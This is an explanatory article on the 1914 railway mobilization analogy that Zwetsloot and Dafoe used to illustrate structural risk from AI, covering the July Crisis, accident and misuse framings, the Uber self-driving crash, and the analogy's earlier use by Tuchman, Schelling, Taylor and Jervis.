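# The 1914 Railway Mobilization Example in Writing on Structural AI Risk

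## Mobilization in 1914, and accidents and misuse in AI

The 1914 railway mobilization example, used in writing on risk from artificial intelligence (AI), comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published on the law and security website Lawfare. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale University, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They argued that AI can do harm even when no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one, and offered the European railways of 1914 as a precedent. According to a prominent interpretation of the First World War, the need to mobilize quickly, on interlocking train schedules, helped cause the war and widen it.

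### How an army mobilized

In 1914 every European great power except Britain relied on conscription. A young man typically served two or three years in the standing army and then went home, but he could be recalled for many years afterwards. In France, according to the encyclopedia article *1914 French mobilization*, he belonged to the reserve from the age of 24 to 34, and then to second-line formations until he was 48. The peacetime army was therefore only part of the force with which a government meant to fight. Mobilization meant calling up the rest and moving the whole force to its assembly areas, usually near a frontier. The word ordinarily covers both steps, but military historians sometimes separate them. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, uses "mobilization" only for the change from peacetime to wartime strength and calls the transport of troops to the deployment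 zone "concentration".

A French reservist already had his instructions at home in his army booklet. According to *A Popular History of The Great War*, on the Lonsdale Battalion's website, the booklet gave the town of his regiment's depot and the day he had to be there by, counted from the mobilization order. The deadline ranged from the first day to the twelfth. The booklet also entitled him to free rail travel to the depot, where he received his weapon and equipment. German units had their muster stations and arms stores close to where the men lived, so a unit could assemble, arm and leave within 24 hours of the order, according to HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe*.

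Paul Ham, in *War by train timetable*, describes how the units then travelled together by rail to stations near the frontier zones, got out, and marched the rest of the way. Ham cites Stevenson's estimate that this required 10,000 trains for France and 1,000 for Britain, which had a much smaller army.

Staffs fixed the schedules in peacetime because there was so little track for so much traffic. Bruno Derrick, in a talk for the British National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, quotes figures from the historian Martin van Creveld. In 1870 a single line could carry at most eight trains a day and a double line twelve; on the eve of the First World War the figures were 40 and 60. Even at the later rate, a double line could carry only 600 trains in ten days, so 10,000 trains would fill about seventeen double lines for the full ten days. This is a rough estimate, since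 many journeys were short ones in the interior. Each train also needed an engine, suitable wagons and somewhere to unload, and the empty wagons had to return for the next load. An officer who moved an army corps to a different line would displace the trains already due to run on it. Derrick notes that German railway builders had put very long platforms in small villages near the French and Belgian borders so that whole trainloads of troops could get out there.

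Planning of this kind had a famous precedent in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. At the start of that war, according to HistoryNet, Prussia sent thirteen corps along nine railway lines. A commission of officers and civilian officials supervised each line, and the railways cut back civilian traffic. Nearly half a million men, with their horses and guns, reached their assembly areas in 11 days. The French army on the frontier was smaller and more poorly organized, and by Derrick's account it had some 100,000 stragglers.

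By 1914 all the continental powers had mobilization plans, but some could carry them out faster than others. Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 railway connections to the Russian border, while Russia had 13 lines to its side, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014). Russia needed a month or more to concentrate its troops, at least twice as long as its two neighbours. German planners counted on this gap. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would first attack France through Belgium and then turn east. But the gap was shrinking. In December 1913 France and Russia concluded a railway agreement that Stevenson writes would have let Russia move its mobilized divisions to the deployment zone up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18.

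### The July Crisis, 23 July to 4 August

On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The diplomatic crisis that followed, known as the July Crisis, ended in general war in early August. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy were allied, as were France and Russia. Britain had an understanding with France and Russia but was not bound to fight beside them.

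Annika Mombauer describes the course of the crisis in *July Crisis 1914*, on 1914-1918-Online, and Gordon Martel follows 1 August almost hour by hour in *The month that changed the world* (2014). The timing of the Austro-Hungarian order against Serbia comes from Austria-Forum, the timing of the tsar's final decision from LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, and the hour of the German note to Belgium from the wartime London chronology on the site *On This Day*.

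| Date | Ultimatums, mobilization orders and declarations of war |
|---|---|
| 23 July | At 6 p.m. Austria-Hungary delivered an ultimatum to Serbia and allowed 48 hours for a reply. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepted nearly all the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off relations and ordered mobilization against Serbia, to begin on 28 July. Serbia was by now mobilizing too. |
| 26 July | Russia put its "Period Preparatory to War" into force, a scheme for speeding up a later mobilization. |
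| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization, withdrew his approval after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and allowed only partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary. |
| 30 July | Nicholas authorized general mobilization for the next day. |
| 31 July | Russia announced its general mobilization, and Austria-Hungary ordered its own. Germany declared a state of imminent danger of war, the step before mobilization. It gave Russia 12 hours to suspend all war measures and France 18 hours to answer whether it would stay neutral in a Russo-German war. |
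| 1 August | The deadline for Russia passed at noon and that for France at 1 p.m. France distributed mobilization notices at 4 p.m. Wilhelm signed the German order at 5 p.m., and Germany declared war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops entered Luxembourg. At 7 p.m. Germany delivered an ultimatum to Belgium, demanding passage for its army. |
| 3 August | Germany declared war on France. Italy announced that it would stay neutral. |
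| 4 August | German troops invaded Belgium. Britain, having received no guarantee of Belgian neutrality, mobilized its army and declared war on Germany. |

Chronologies differ on some of these events. LibreTexts dates the invasion of Belgium to 3 August, a day too early. Mombauer treats the Russian measures of 26 July as a partial mobilization, whereas Stevenson maintains that the Preparatory Period was not mobilization. This distinction affects which power counts as having mobilized first. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

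A mobilization order also had different consequences in different countries. Austria-Hungary's took three days to come into effect, partly because a weekend fell in between. By Martel's account, no one had declared war or fired a shot by the morning of 27 July, more than 36 hours after the deadline to Serbia expired. On 1 August Nicholas asked Wilhelm for an assurance that German mobilization, like Russia's, did not mean war. The same day, the French cabinet called up the reserves but forbade its troops to come within ten kilometres of the frontier. General Joffre, the French chief of staff, had threatened to resign unless the government mobilized, and warned that France was already two days behind Germany. But Germany's deployment plan itself led across neutral territory, and its first troops were in Luxembourg the morning after the order.

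In the popular account of the 1914 mobilization, railway timetables forced leaders into war. Each general staff believed that the side whose trains arrived first would have the advantage, and none could halt or redirect its trains without throwing its army into confusion. When one power mobilized, the next therefore had to follow, and statesmen who would have preferred to negotiate ran out of time. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made this account famous as "war by timetable", and Ham likens the dispatch of the first train to pushing the nuclear button. Historians dispute the story. Derrick suggests that the railways may have been a catalyst and the conflicting alliances the more important cause. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, rejects the idea of an unintended slide into war and argues that small groups of leaders chose war knowing the risks. Mombauer finds no consensus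 on the war's origins after more than a century of argument.

### Accident risk and misuse risk

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article, people who discussed harm from AI usually sorted it into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Researchers working on this risk try to make systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into why a system behaves as it does, and robust, so that it does not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar circumstances.

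Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. For example, a fraudster might use deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures, video or audio) to trick people into giving up their passwords. The system may work exactly as its designers intended, so better engineering to prevent accidents would not help much. People who worry about misuse focus instead on who can obtain a capability and whether researchers should submit some results for review before publishing them.

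Definitions of misuse vary. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone describe it as using AI for a malicious purpose. A firm that uses AI unethically for profit, without intending harm, is arguably not misusing it under this definition, but would be under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. The choice of definition partly affects whether accidents and misuse cover every risk, because a broad enough definition of misuse includes much of what a narrow one omits.

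"Accident" also has a narrower sense here than in everyday speech. People sometimes call the First World War an accident because they believe it was an inadvertent war, one that none of the main leaders wanted when the crisis began. That belief is about the leaders' aims, whereas an accident in the AI sense requires a technical system to behave in a way nobody intended. A troop train that reached the frontier on time behaved as intended.

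### Security dilemma, preemption, structure and agency

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own defence make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Russia's army reorganization of 1910 is a fair illustration. According to Stevenson, the reform let the army move more quickly from peacetime to wartime strength. Its designers wanted the army to operate more efficiently in any direction, not specifically against Germany and Austria-Hungary. They moved the centre of gravity of the peacetime forces back from the Polish frontier, and the plan for concentrating troops was cautious and defensive. Officials in Berlin and Vienna, however, focused on the faster mobilization. Stevenson regards the reorganization as the best candidate for the start of the land arms race, in which Germany passed new army laws in 1912 and 1913, France lengthened military service from two years to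 three, and Russia adopted a large expansion programme.

It is only a fair illustration, because not all the later alarm rested on a misreading, as Russia did adopt a much more aggressive war plan in 1912. Stevenson also cautions that describing a spiral of action and reaction does not explain how it begins. He attributes its start to Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and to a series of diplomatic crises in Morocco and the Balkans.

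Preemption means acting first because one expects the other side to act soon and would be much worse off acting second. Both conditions have to hold. A government has less reason to hurry if it expects an attack but can absorb it, or if a first blow would hurt it badly but it sees no sign of one coming. When both conditions hold for two rivals at once, each may move early simply because it fears that the other will, even if neither wanted to fight. Preemption differs from preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker in some years' time. The two are easily confused in discussions of 1914. When the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, told his colleagues on 7 July that they should get ahead of their enemies through a "timely reckoning" with Serbia, he was thinking of Russia's growing strength over the long term, not of a Russian attack that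 he expected within days.

Social scientists use "agency" for the choices particular people make and could have made differently, and "structure" for the incentives, constraints and available information that anyone in their position would face. To explain 1914, a historian might cite Berchtold's wish for war with Serbia as a matter of agency, and the alliances or the time each army took to assemble as matters of structure. Herwig complains that university courses favour the "big" structural factors, although in each country he and his colleagues studied, roughly five to ten people made the decision. He grants that the big factors helped to form those people's assumptions. Otte (2014), in *July Crisis*, also looks for the answer in what men did rather than in vast impersonal forces, but endorses Marx's remark that people make their own history in circumstances they have not chosen.

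Thinking about risk in terms of accidents and misuse directs attention to what people could have done differently. An engineer could have taken more care, or somebody could have denied a criminal access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a structural perspective by also looking at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of decision-makers, and how those incentives and surroundings shape the technology.

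## The railway passage in the 2019 article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that people who analyse accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before a harm, when somebody misuses a technology or a system does something unintended. Analysts who stop there will mostly propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment for culpable individuals. They argued that the chain of causes is often much longer and that policymakers could intervene at many more points along it.

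To look further back along the causal chain, Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked two questions. The first is whether AI could change political, social and economic structures in ways that push even well-meaning and competent decision-makers towards harmful or risky choices. The second is whether existing structures help to cause harm from AI, including harm that at first looks like simply an accident or misuse. They treated structure as a perspective, though later writers have also used "structural risk" as the name of a category.

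Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways as an example of technology affecting structure, since the trains changed the situation in which governments had to make decisions. They leave out the reverse effect, that military rivalry also shaped the railways, down to the length of the platforms in German border villages.

### The argument as a set of premises

The passage is three sentences long. Written out step by step, the argument is as follows:

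1. Nobody deliberately misused the railways.
2. The railways worked as intended.
3. Their interlocking schedules made governments decide on mobilization quickly, and mobilize fully or not at all.
4. Having to decide in this way contributed to the outbreak of the war and to its scope.
5. A technology can therefore do great harm without misuse or malfunction.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe qualified almost every part of the passage and did not assert any of the first four steps outright. They attributed the third and fourth to other people's interpretation of the war. The first and second appear only in their concluding sentence, as conditions under which technologies such as railways could still do harm.

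| Wording | What it qualifies |
|---|---|
| "a prominent interpretation" | The claim about the railways is well known. Whether it is right, or whether most historians accept it, remains open. |
| "a contributing factor" | The railways need not have been the main cause of the war, or enough to cause it by themselves. |
| "many argue" and "largely" | Some scholars may deny that the war came from defensive decisions and uncertainty, and some of the decisions may have been aggressive. |
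| "continues to be debated" | Historians and political scientists disagree about how important the railways were. |
| "could have potentially" | The conclusion is about what such technologies might do, not about what the railways did in 1914. |

The passage's cautious conclusion, that a technology could have bad effects without misuse or malfunction, is hard to fault. An imaginary railway would support it as well as a real one. But the example illustrates a stronger claim. Just before the passage, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that technologies "often" create risk by shaping environments and incentives. The railways make this claim easier to picture, but one contested case is little evidence of how common the effect is.

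Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not name the historians who hold the interpretation or those who dispute it. By 2019, the comparison itself was already a subject of study. Gavin (2017), in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a chapter on "the 1914 railroad analogy" in a book about cyber conflict, warned that too many confounding factors hinder comparisons between events more than a century apart, let alone between technologies.

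The third premise combines two properties of the schedules, their speed and their all-or-nothing design, that could have had different effects. Speed leaves less time for diplomacy, so it mainly affects whether a crisis ends in war. An all-or-nothing schedule prevents a government from threatening one opponent without alarming the others, so it has more effect on how many countries fight. A historian could therefore accept that the railways widened the war but deny that they helped start it.

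It is also debatable whether the railways "required" anything, since a country with excellent railways and no hostile neighbours could take its time mobilizing. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe discussed an old argument that technology merely opens a door and does not force people through it. He replied that military and economic competition forces them through. Applied to 1914, this would mean that the railways put pressure on governments because rival armies also had them and expected an advantage from being ready first.

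Staff officers drew up the schedules. Track and rolling stock limited what the officers could plan, but some of the schedules' rigidity may have come from their own choices. To that extent, the war would be an organizational failure, meaning harm caused by an organization's routines, plans or internal interests rather than by its leaders' aims or by rivalry between organizations.

### Defensive decisions and uncertainty

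The passage also claims, in a subordinate clause, that the war "was largely the result of defensive decisions and uncertainty". Whether this is true doesn't depend on whether the railways mattered. Governments that feared attack and misread one another might have ended up at war even if their armies had marched on foot. Alternatively, leaders who wanted a war might have welcomed a tight railway schedule because it gave everyone else less time to stop them.

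The first premise, that nobody misused the railways, depends on this claim. If the leaders of one power used the railways to send troops into a war of aggression, they used them unethically. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad definition, the example would then be at least partly a case of misuse, even if the trains ran well. Disputes about what the leaders wanted therefore matter to the argument as much as disputes about timetables.

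The answer may also differ from one European government to another. One may have wanted a war, perhaps a small one, while another mobilized out of fear. The railways would then have been a tool of aggression for the first and a source of pressure on the second. The word "largely" allows for this mixture, but the example would then no longer show harm that happened without anyone misusing anything.

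### The counterfactual test and the avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated structure from agency by asking what each perspective would have an analyst change. An analyst concerned with accidents or misuse would change the behaviour of a single agent, the engineer or the malicious user, expecting that this could make harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would not have that effect.

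A risk is structural if it would have stayed about the same had any one actor behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone use the comparison to explain why changing one agent might achieve so little. Many different people could set off the avalanche, so preventing it by stopping people would mean stopping every one of them. They describe this as essentially the same idea as the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to much the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. For 1914, the corresponding claim would be that if the Sarajevo assassination had failed, or Austria-Hungary had had a different foreign minister, some other event or person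 would probably have brought on a general war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not apply the test to 1914. The result would depend on how one describes the outcome. One changed decision might well have prevented a general war from beginning in the first days of August 1914, for example if Nicholas II had kept to partial mobilization on 30 July. A general war at some time in the 1910s would have been harder for any one person to prevent, because another crisis could have followed. Avalanches raise the same difficulty, since a skier who stays at home may prevent today's slide but not one later in the winter.

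The test also concerns the level of risk, which is a probability, and a single event such as the First World War does not show how likely it was. To show that the slope was steep, a historian would need other evidence, such as earlier crises that nearly led to war or plans that would have worked the same way under different leaders.

The comparison with snow is also limited because a skier usually doesn't know that the next turn will release an avalanche, while a minister who signs a mobilization order may understand the danger and accept it. The dangerous conditions do not settle how much blame such a minister deserves. People had also created those conditions, through alliances, conscription laws and railway agreements.

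Some of Dafoe's later remarks fit poorly with a structural reading of 1914. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that in crises and other pivotal moments a great deal often depends on the ideas and character of key individuals. He gave this as a reason for joining Google DeepMind, where he could advise people likely to influence the course of AI. The July Crisis was such a moment, and the small groups of decision-makers Herwig describes were its key individuals.

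In the same interview, however, Dafoe observed that scholars who study events up close tend to conclude that individuals and ideas matter most, while those who study long periods lean towards determinism. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. If so, particular people could have decided whether war came in the summer of 1914, while structure determined how dangerous the whole period was. But the railway passage is about the outbreak and scope of one war, so the close-up view seems more relevant.

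### Nuclear forces that can no longer hide

After the railway passage, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed questions to ask about any technology, including whether it makes defensive and offensive actions harder to tell apart, creates more uncertainty, or makes competition look winner-take-all. The railway story fits all three reasonably well. For example, an army assembling near the frontier looks much the same to a neighbour whether it means to attack or to defend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked whether a technology opens a new trade-off between safety and performance, which has no obvious counterpart in the story. They used different cases for that and other structural effects.

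The article's main example of AI's effect on structure concerns second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends on these forces surviving. Some analysts had suggested that AI, combined with other new technologies, could improve data collection and processing enough for a state to track, and perhaps destroy, its rival's missiles, submarines and command systems. A government that feared this might escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate, even if its aims were purely defensive.

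Dafoe had already described the danger in May 2018, in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility* (2018). He mentioned satellite imagery, undersea sensors and submersibles that could reveal most missile submarines and mobile missiles, and hypersonic missiles that would leave a government less time to decide whether to retaliate.

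The danger in the nuclear scenario, as in the timetable story, is preemption under time pressure. But in 1914 the railways that put governments under this pressure also carried their armies to the front, so they had a direct role in the war as well. In the nuclear scenario, the fighting might not involve AI at all, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI would still have raised the risk of war. The nuclear case is therefore the clearer example of a technology that does harm only by changing the situation.

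In the nuclear case, a government's fear that its submarines have become visible could be enough, whether or not they have. Railway capacity was easier to observe, since a general staff could count the lines running to its frontier and estimate how many trains they would carry. The greater uncertainty in 1914 was about the other side's intentions.

The nuclear example has the disadvantage of being hypothetical, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wrote that it "remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is". The railway example comes from a real war, although the railways' role in it is disputed.

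The 2019 article also discusses cyber operations, in which states might feel pressure to break into each other's networks first, and several effects on society: monopolies, the replacement of workers and the loss of privacy. If AI gives large companies a growing advantage, a monopoly can form over many years without a crisis or a deadline. The railway example illustrates one kind of structural effect, the pressure to act quickly against a rival, but does little to explain slower ones.

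### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a road accident to illustrate how existing structures affect AI. In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

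The official investigation ended nine months after the article appeared, and its findings differ from it in some ways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so critics of the car's perception had been partly right.

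By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one without exceeding its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking just to soften an impact, and relied on the human operator to step in. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works) as contributing factors, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing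 outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

These findings support Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last causal step. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions by an organization. But most of those actions and decisions were made inside one company, and the board's statement of probable cause does not mention competitors or the new chief executive. On this evidence, the crash is a better example of organizational failure than of pressure from rival firms, though competition may have contributed to the poor safety culture.

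The counterfactual test again produces two results. If this operator had been watching the road, the crash would probably not have happened, which counts against a structural reading. But the NTSB described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so a different operator might have caused a similar crash on another night. In that case, replacing one person would have done little to reduce the risk of testing cars in this way.

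The crash also shows that an accident can have structural causes, which the railway passage cannot show because it depends on a technology that worked as intended. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone classify the crash as both accidental and structural. A commenter there objected to calling it simply an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realized their decision would probably make the cars less safe.

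The same discussion lists finer distinctions from law, including recklessness and negligence, which fall between intent and accident. Recklessness would also be a useful category for 1914, because it describes a leader who did not want a general war but knowingly risked one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguished problems within a country from problems between countries. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can use regulation and legal liability to change the pressures on every company at once, but states have no comparable authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Work's scenario is much closer to 1914 than the Uber crash is, because a rival's speed makes a dangerous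 choice seem necessary. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, outside the military field, the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer as evidence that states can sometimes restrain such competition.

### Dafoe's slides of January 2019

Five weeks before the article appeared, Dafoe gave a talk at a conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, lists it in the programme for 5 January. One of the slides, which Dafoe titled *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, credits the idea of structural risks from AI to Zwetsloot and himself. Beside accidents and misuse it lists eight "structural sources of risk":

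- diffuse harms and benefits
- high uncertainty
- a fast-moving, dynamic problem
- irreversible achievements
- unclear responsibility
- dual-use technology that is broadly available
- a highly technical subject
- competitive incentives

The text of the slides does not mention railways or 1914, though Dafoe may have mentioned them aloud. The same eight items appear earlier in the talk as "governance properties of AI", under a heading about why governing AI will not be easy. They are mostly features of AI as a policy problem. Uncertainty and competitive incentives would also fit the timetable story, but the list does not include a crisis in which leaders must choose within hours or an all-or-nothing decision.

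The slides suggest that Zwetsloot and Dafoe already had the structural perspective before they used the railways of the First World War to illustrate it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe made a related point with Japan as his main historical case. Japan had largely given up firearms for some two centuries when an American squadron of steamships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Within about 15 years it had undergone a revolution and begun to modernize, under a pressure that worked over years rather than days.

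## The railway story in nuclear and cyber strategy

Zwetsloot and Dafoe could tell the railway story in three sentences partly because it was already familiar. Writers on nuclear weapons had used the mobilizations of 1914 as a warning since the early 1960s, and in 2017 a historian tried comparing the mobilizations to cyber operations. Some of these writers worried about generals with inflexible plans, others about weapons that a government would have to use early or lose.

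### Tuchman and the Cuban missile crisis

The American historian Barbara Tuchman published *The Guns of August*, a narrative of the war's first month, early in 1962. It spent more than forty weeks on the best-seller list and won a Pulitzer Prize. In one scene, set in Berlin on the evening of 1 August 1914, Wilhelm II wanted to send his whole army east against Russia because he briefly believed that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that the arrangements had taken a year to work out and "once settled it cannot be altered". Tuchman called this the inevitable phrase "when military plans dictate policy". She also noted that a German general later argued that four of the seven armies could have deployed in the east by 15 August, so even in her account Moltke may have been a greater obstacle than the railways.

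Tuchman left out the fighting between Austria-Hungary and its neighbours. In a 1962 review of the book, Harold Gordon complained that she ignored the Austrian war plan entirely. Her readers would learn the German schedule well but little about what Austria-Hungary was doing, though it began the crisis.

President John F. Kennedy read the book some months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) reports that Kennedy insisted that his aides read it and had copies sent to every American military base in the world. One of his favourite passages was an exchange in which one German statesman asks how it all happened and another answers, "Ah, if only one knew."

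Two people close to Kennedy remembered him drawing different lessons from Tuchman's book, one about military organizations and the other about individuals. General Maxwell Taylor, who advised him during the crisis, wrote in a memoir quoted by the publisher Library of America that Kennedy had concluded from the book that rigid mobilization plans on both sides made it impossible for diplomats to prevent the war. Taylor recalled Kennedy using it as evidence that generals tend to have a single solution, which leaves political leaders to choose between doing nothing and accepting an inflexible war plan. In a passage from Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, given in SuperSummary's study guide, the president says that the European powers tumbled into war through stupidity, misunderstandings and "personal complexes of inferiority and grandeur".

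The president also told his brother that he would not follow a course that would let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. NEH's *The Dramatist* places the conversation on the evening of 26 October. Robert Kennedy's memoir gives the same date but calls it a Saturday instead of a Friday. The error is minor, but Dobbs warns that the early accounts of the crisis, including this memoir, told the story from the Kennedys' point of view.

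The book's influence on Kennedy's decisions is hard to judge. He chose a naval quarantine of Cuba over the air strike that some advisers wanted, a choice that fits either version of the lesson. But he already distrusted military assurances. Dobbs traces this distrust to Kennedy's command of a patrol boat in the Second World War and to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961.

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, used the same argument during the crisis. On 22 October he refused an American request for a NATO alert, which would have required Britain to call up reservists. He wrote in his diary that he had told NATO's commander that "mobilization" had sometimes caused war. Macmillan knew Tuchman's book, but he had also fought on the Western Front, so he may not have taken the idea from her.

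### Schelling on forces that cannot wait

The railways play a larger part in *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long extracts from his chapter on mutual alarm. Schelling wrote that railways and army reserves meshed into a mechanism that was hard to stop once started. Staffs had planned only for haste, so any pause would have disrupted the movement like a slowdown at Grand Central station in the rush hour. Stopping was also dangerous, and because a country took the same steps to prepare for defense as for attack, its enemy could not tell which it intended.

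Schelling used Russia's position in July 1914 as his example. Full mobilization would have been a sensible precaution against Germany, but it would also have threatened Germany and might have provoked German mobilization in return. Partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would not have threatened Germany, but Russia could not have converted it into full mobilization later and would have been exposed to a German attack.

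In Schelling's account, the danger came from railways combined with reserves and open land frontiers. He argued that if a hundred miles of rough water had separated each country from its worst enemy, the technology of 1914 would have favoured the defender. The invader's troopships would have been vulnerable at sea, while the defender would have had good communications and supplies on land.

He then looked for the same problem in nuclear forces. On warning of an attack, bombers can take off so that missiles will not catch them on the ground. They should then fly towards their targets, because circling wastes fuel. If the government recalls them, they land short of fuel, with tired crews and no longer coordinated with one another, and are less ready for war than before they left. A government that has sent up its bombers therefore has a reason to attack before it loses the chance.

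Early liquid-fuelled missiles could create a similar trap. Fuelling might take fifteen minutes to an hour, and a fuelled missile could not stay ready indefinitely. After ordering fuelling, a government would feel pressure to fire before the missile became unusable. If it foresaw that pressure, it might be afraid to fuel the missile at all.

Even civil defence could work this way. Shelters work best if people enter them before the war starts, but filling them would signal to the other side that the government expected war and perhaps meant to begin it. People could not stay underground for ever, so after two or three weeks leaders might have to choose between fighting soon and sending everyone home.

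Schelling's main concern was how much a country would lose by waiting, rather than speed alone. A solid-fuelled missile in a hardened silo is ready to fire far sooner than a mobilizing army, yet he preferred it to the weapons it replaced because its owner could sit through a false alarm. The worst confrontation, he wrote, is one in which each side thinks it can win by moving first and will lose if it is slow. His remedy was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack, such as missile submarines, so that both sides could safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Quick warning systems were a weaker protection because they left leaders a few minutes to choose between starting a war by mistake and losing their power to retaliate.

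Schelling conceded that some instability might discourage small wars, since governments might be readier to start them if nobody feared that a crisis could get out of hand. He compared this to passengers, who may behave better in a canoe than in a rowboat because a canoe tips more easily. He also quoted the military historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance" of national leaders in 1914 about how mobilization worked. Schelling expected leaders in a nuclear crisis to be equally inexperienced, but thought they could at least study the procedures beforehand.

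Schelling credited "every new book on the First World War" with making the role of technology better understood. Tuchman's was a recent and very popular one, but he named no author there, so the remark does not prove that he drew on her. He had already set out his theory of preemption in 1958, before her book appeared, in a paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack for the defence think tank RAND.

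### Taylor's failed deterrent

The story's usual name comes from A. J. P. Taylor's *War by time-table* (1969). All the powers' mobilization plans relied on railways, and Taylor considered this a flaw that made general war unavoidable once a crisis had set the plans in motion. Derrick quotes his claim that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On the publisher's page for one edition of the book, the historian Gary Sheffield recommends it while calling the thesis "hugely controversial".

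Short versions of Taylor's thesis usually omit his claim that the timetables were meant to deter war. He argued that each government expected its readiness to discourage the others, but that this readiness drove them all into the conflict. The parallel was uncomfortable in 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union were also relying on readiness to prevent a war.

van Creveld, in *Slithering into War*, recalls that almost to the end of his life Taylor expected another crisis like those before 1914 to bring on a third world war sooner or later. Van Creveld, a military historian, sees a critical difference. Before nuclear weapons, a country that lost a war did not risk the annihilation of most of its people. Schelling had taken a middle position, since he thought that leaders could make such a war much less likely by changing their weapons and procedures. Taylor's version leaves little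 room for that, because it treats deterrence itself as what eventually fails.

### Jervis and the journal issue of 1984

The political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* placed 1914 within a general theory of when one state's efforts to protect itself will most alarm others. The theory has two variables. The first is whether other states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. The second is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

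Jervis split the second variable into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb a blow. He expected the first question to matter mainly for arms races and the second mainly for crises.

Jervis used the years before 1914 as one of his illustrations. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck had convinced statesmen that attack had the advantage, and they assumed the next war would be similar. Governments therefore sought allies in advance and reacted sharply to one another's arms spending. Geography added to Germany's difficulty, because it could not hold off France and Russia together. Jervis thought even a Germany content with its borders would almost have been forced to adopt something like the Schlieffen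 Plan.

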